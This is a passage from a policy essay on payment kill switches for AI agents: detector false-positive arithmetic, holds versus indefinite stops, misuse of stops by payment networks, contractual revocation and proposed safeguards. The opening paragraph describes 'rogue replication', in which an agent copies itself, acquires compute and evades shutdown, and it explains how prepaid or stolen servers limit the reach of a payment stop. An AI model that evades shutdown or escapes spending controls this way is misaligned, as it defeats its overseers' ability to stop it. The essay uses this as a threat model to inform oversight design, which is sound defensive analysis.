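Payment controls matter more for an agent that has to buy what it needs. Reid and colleagues recommend caps on cumulative spending as one way to contain "rogue replication", in which an agent copies itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown. A payment stop might still take effect slowly, because an agent that has prepaid for a month of server time can keep running for up to a month after its card stops working. An agent that runs on stolen computing power doesn't need a card to keep running. Blycha and colleagues cite Anthropic's *AI Models May Be Capable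 of Self-Replicating without Access to a Datacenter* (2026), which suggests that rented servers may not be a dependable bottleneck.

The switch is therefore effective against unauthorised spending and partly effective against agents that need to buy resources. It would be close to useless against a cyberattack that requires no purchases.

### When most stops are mistakes

Even a very accurate detector can make mostly mistaken stops if misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 10 million agents are making payments and 1,000 of them are misbehaving. A detector catches 99% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. It produces:

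- 990 correct stops (99% of 1,000);
- 9,999 mistaken stops (0.1% of 9,999,000);
- 10,989 stops in total, of which about 91% are mistaken.

These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on how many bad agents the detector catches. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add only ten correct stops. To cut mistaken stops to half of all stops, the detector would have to flag innocent agents about one-tenth as often.

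Repeated checks make the problem worse. If the detector examined every agent daily and its errors were random, about 31% of well-behaved agents would be stopped by mistake at least once in a year. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on agents with unusual habits, such as one that buys medical supplies at night for a disabled user.

How much this matters depends on what a stop does. An indefinite stop lasts until the user gets it reversed, while a one-hour hold ends unless a human reviewer confirms it. In a hypothetical case, each misbehaving agent would cause $1,000 of losses if not stopped, an indefinite stop costs an innocent user $200, and a one-hour hold costs her $1. Each review costs $10, and reviewers mistakenly confirm 5% of holds on innocent users and release 5% of holds on misbehaving agents.

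| | Indefinite stop | One-hour hold with review |
|---|---|---|
| Losses prevented | $990,000 | $941,000 |
| Cost to innocent users | $2,000,000 | $110,000 |
| Cost of reviews | None | $110,000 |
| Net result | –$1,010,000 | +$721,000 |

Replacing an indefinite stop with a hold changes the same detector from doing more harm than good to doing considerably more good than harm. Reviewers would still confirm about 500 mistaken stops alongside 940 correct ones, so roughly a third of the remaining stops would be wrong, and the affected users would need an appeal.

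Existing designs include holds of this kind. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying AI agents, proposes that a bank hold ambiguous payments until it has reconciled them and send unresolved requests to human staff. *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (2026) describes a system that checks legal requirements at the moment of payment and has a procedure for resolving cases in which some are still pending. Reid and colleagues also suggest clearance periods, during which a principal can cancel a deal before it becomes final.

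An hour's hold barely matters for a pair of shoes, but it may make the user lose the last hotel room in town. Agents that buy data by the second can't wait for a person, so an automatic spending limit suits them better. *TrustBound* also showed that a hold can't recall a payment that has already been sent.

Reviewers are a further weakness. At six minutes a case, 10,989 reviews take about 1,100 hours. Blycha and colleagues, drawing on Reid and colleagues, warn that reviewing large numbers of cases tires people until they approve by reflex. Reviewers who see about ten false alarms for every real one might start lifting every stop. If their employer could be liable for a missed fraud but not for a mistaken stop, they might instead confirm every stop.

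### Rivals, causes and whole categories

Payment companies could use even an accurate detector for a bad purpose, because they compete with some of the businesses whose agents they might stop. Suppose a customer keeps $20,000 in an account that pays 0.1% a year, or $20. Her agent finds an insured account that pays 4%, or $800, and offers to move the money. Her bank would lose a cheap deposit, and it could call the transfer suspicious.

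Economists and analysts fear that agents will move deposits in this way, according to Mint. JPMorgan, Citigroup, Bank of America and Capital One recently restricted agents' access to consumer deposit accounts over the safety of personal information. That is a serious concern, and nobody has shown that it was a pretext. But the restriction also protects the banks' deposits, so outsiders can't tell from the decision alone how much each motive mattered.

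Merchants are also turning agents away. Amazon has blocked Meta's shopping assistant, Muse, and United Airlines bars outside agents from its booking systems, according to *KI-Bots übernehmen Kreditkarten*, a report on the German financial news site wallstreet-online. Each refusal applies to only one seller, so Muse can still shop elsewhere. If a card network withdrew its approval of Muse, it could affect every shop that relied on it.

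A switch aimed at payers could also let a network suppress a disliked cause without being noticed. Suppose thousands of people tell their agents to give $10 a month to a publisher like WikiLeaks. Closing the publisher's account would attract attention, but the network could instead classify automatic donations to "unverified" organisations as risky agent behaviour, and donors would see only scattered declined charges. *Backpage v. Dart* would forbid an official to coerce the network into this, but someone would first have to discover that it had happened. The US executive order on debanking might apply, but it gives donors no right to sue.

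Companies might also drop whole categories of agents for convenience, as banks did with payday lenders during Operation Choke Point. Agents that buy prescription drugs or adult content would be obvious candidates. Even a company with no objection to these agents or their users might drop them, because they would bring in little revenue compared with the cost of checking them, and the *Fleites* case gives networks a reason to avoid customers they have received complaints about.

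A shared score could spread one company's refusal to others. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are planning common rules for identifying agents, called Know-Your-Agent, according to Realtid's *Betaljättarnas drag*, an article on a Swedish business news site. An Ant executive said that an agent registered with Ant would not have to register again with Visa or Mastercard. This would save developers a lot of work, but a bad mark from one company could also count against an agent at the others.

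Under the plan, each network keeps its own approval and risk process, so a developer refused by one might be accepted by another. But Mastercard also lets banks accept merchants on MATCH, and many banks still refuse them. The three companies have not published a timetable or technical specification, and they have not settled who is responsible for mistaken purchases or how users can dispute them.

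### Revocation by contract and across organisations

Blycha and colleagues propose a "legal kill switch". An independent registry would list every agent and name the person or company responsible for it. The parties to a deal would write the conditions for ending the agent's authority into a contract, with some clauses in a form that software can apply.

Suppose a retailer's agent orders stock from a supplier, and software on each side checks the agent's authority before every order. The contract might end that authority if the agent breaches a spending limit, the contract expires, the retailer gives the instruction, or a court or other body with binding power decides against the agent. The system then cancels the agent's credential and those of any sub-agents it created. The contract can also require notice or time to fix a breach, or reduce the agent's powers instead of ending them.

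Cancelling a token leaves a legal problem open. Suppose the retailer revokes the agent's authority at noon, and at 12:05 the agent orders $5,000 of stock from a supplier that doesn't know about the revocation. Under common law the retailer may still have to honour the order, because it had presented the agent as authorised and the supplier acted in good faith. The proposed system would address this by sending the revocation to the supplier's software and recording when it arrived. The contract would decide who bears any loss between the revocation and its arrival.

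The proposal would improve on most of the historical cutoffs because the grounds for revocation would be written down before any dispute. In *DataCell v. Valitor*, the customer had a contract that a court could enforce. But a developer negotiating with Visa or Mastercard would probably have to accept the network's standard terms. If those terms allowed revocation whenever an agent might damage the network's brand, the system would only apply a vague rule more quickly.

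Blycha and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses. An agent running on someone's own hardware can ignore the system, although participants would refuse to deal with it. They haven't settled whether the registry must be independent of the companies that operate the control software. Their claims that the design prevents particular failures still need a formal specification, a full account of possible attacks and results from simulations. Revocation might also need new legislation to count as notice to anyone outside the contract.

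Reid and colleagues start from what organisations can control together. In one of their examples, a company lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. Checking the limit again before committing would have prevented this, and a cooling-off period would have given the manager a chance to cancel.

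They also discuss circuit breakers, which halt activity across many agents when monitoring detects a dangerous pattern, much as stock exchanges suspend trading during a crash. A halt could be useful if faulty agents were triggering one another faster than anyone could identify them. But it is the least accurate way to stop them, because in the example of 10 million agents, it would stop 9,999,000 that were behaving properly along with the 1,000 that weren't.

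No standards body has brought together the operators who would have to coordinate such a halt across platforms. Reid and colleagues also find it unclear what legal protection an operator would have for triggering one, which might discourage a company from acting in a real emergency. Complete immunity would make companies too quick to act, as it did with the Canadian banks that could freeze a doubtful account without fear of a lawsuit.

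### Which safeguards would have changed the outcome

Published grounds would have helped the game developers of 2025 only if the grounds were specific. Mastercard's rule against brand damage was already public, and the developers still couldn't learn which games broke it. A useful rule for agents would name observable conduct, such as attempting a payment outside the principal's instructions or using a stolen key. Visa now has an explicit rule for agent transactions, while Mastercard's public processing rules don't mention agents, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons.

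A duty to use the narrowest effective stop would have changed the Backpage cutoff. Visa and Mastercard's banks could have stopped payments for adult ads alone, as American Express had. The same duty would have protected DataCell's other clients. For agents, it would normally mean holding one payment or cancelling one token before withdrawing approval from a whole product. The payment company should be free to go further if attackers are exploiting the same fault in every copy of an agent, but it should have to explain why a narrower stop wouldn't work.

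Stops could also expire unless someone renews them. WikiLeaks lost card payments for more than two years without facing charges. With a 30-day limit, the companies would have had to renew the cutoff almost 30 times and state a current reason each time. A determined company could renew automatically, so expiry is much more useful if the reasons have to change when the evidence does. It would most help people whom a company has forgotten, such as users of an agent whose developer fixed the fault weeks ago.

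Many of the businesses that lost accounts during Operation Choke Point received only vague explanations. Specific reasons would have shown them whether a bank objected to their returned debits, which they could try to reduce, or to their entire trade. Britain's new rules offer a model, but their 90 days' notice is far too long when an agent may be emptying an account. The company should stop the payment first and explain immediately afterwards. It should send the explanation to the principal through a separate channel, because a message to a hijacked agent might reach only the attacker.

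An appeal to the company that made the decision gives a user limited protection. Sellers accused of counterfeiting under the 2011 agreement had only this kind of appeal, whereas broadband customers accused of piracy could go to an arbitrator. EFF notes that the European Parliament's economic committee called in 2012 for objective rules on when card companies may refuse payments, but someone would still have to apply those rules. An arbitrator would be too expensive for a $60 purchase but could reasonably hear cases about a whole agent or developer, with a quick human review for single tokens. Lifting the stop during an appeal would be dangerous if the agent might be stealing, so a low spending limit could apply until the appeal is decided.

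Official requests to payment companies need a public log. If Visa and Mastercard had published what lawmakers' staff asked of them in 2010, donors and courts would have known much sooner whether anyone had threatened the companies. The log should include phone calls and meetings, since FDIC examiners rarely wrote down their "moral suasion". Some entries would have to stay secret during a criminal investigation but could be published later. No log would capture banks' guesses about what their regulators want, and such guesses may have caused many of the account closures of that period.

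Companies would probably resist compensation more than any other safeguard. Valitor's customers waited six years for damages after winning in Iceland's Supreme Court, and few users would sue over a lost hotel room. A small automatic payment would be more practical. At $5 for each mistaken hold, the detector in the example would cost its operator about $50,000, giving the operator a reason to reduce false alarms. American Express has already promised to cover mistaken purchases by registered agents, The Paypers reports, but users would need a similar promise for payments that are wrongly held. Compensation for good-faith mistakes would have to stay modest, or a bank might let a suspicious agent continue rather than risk paying for a wrong guess.
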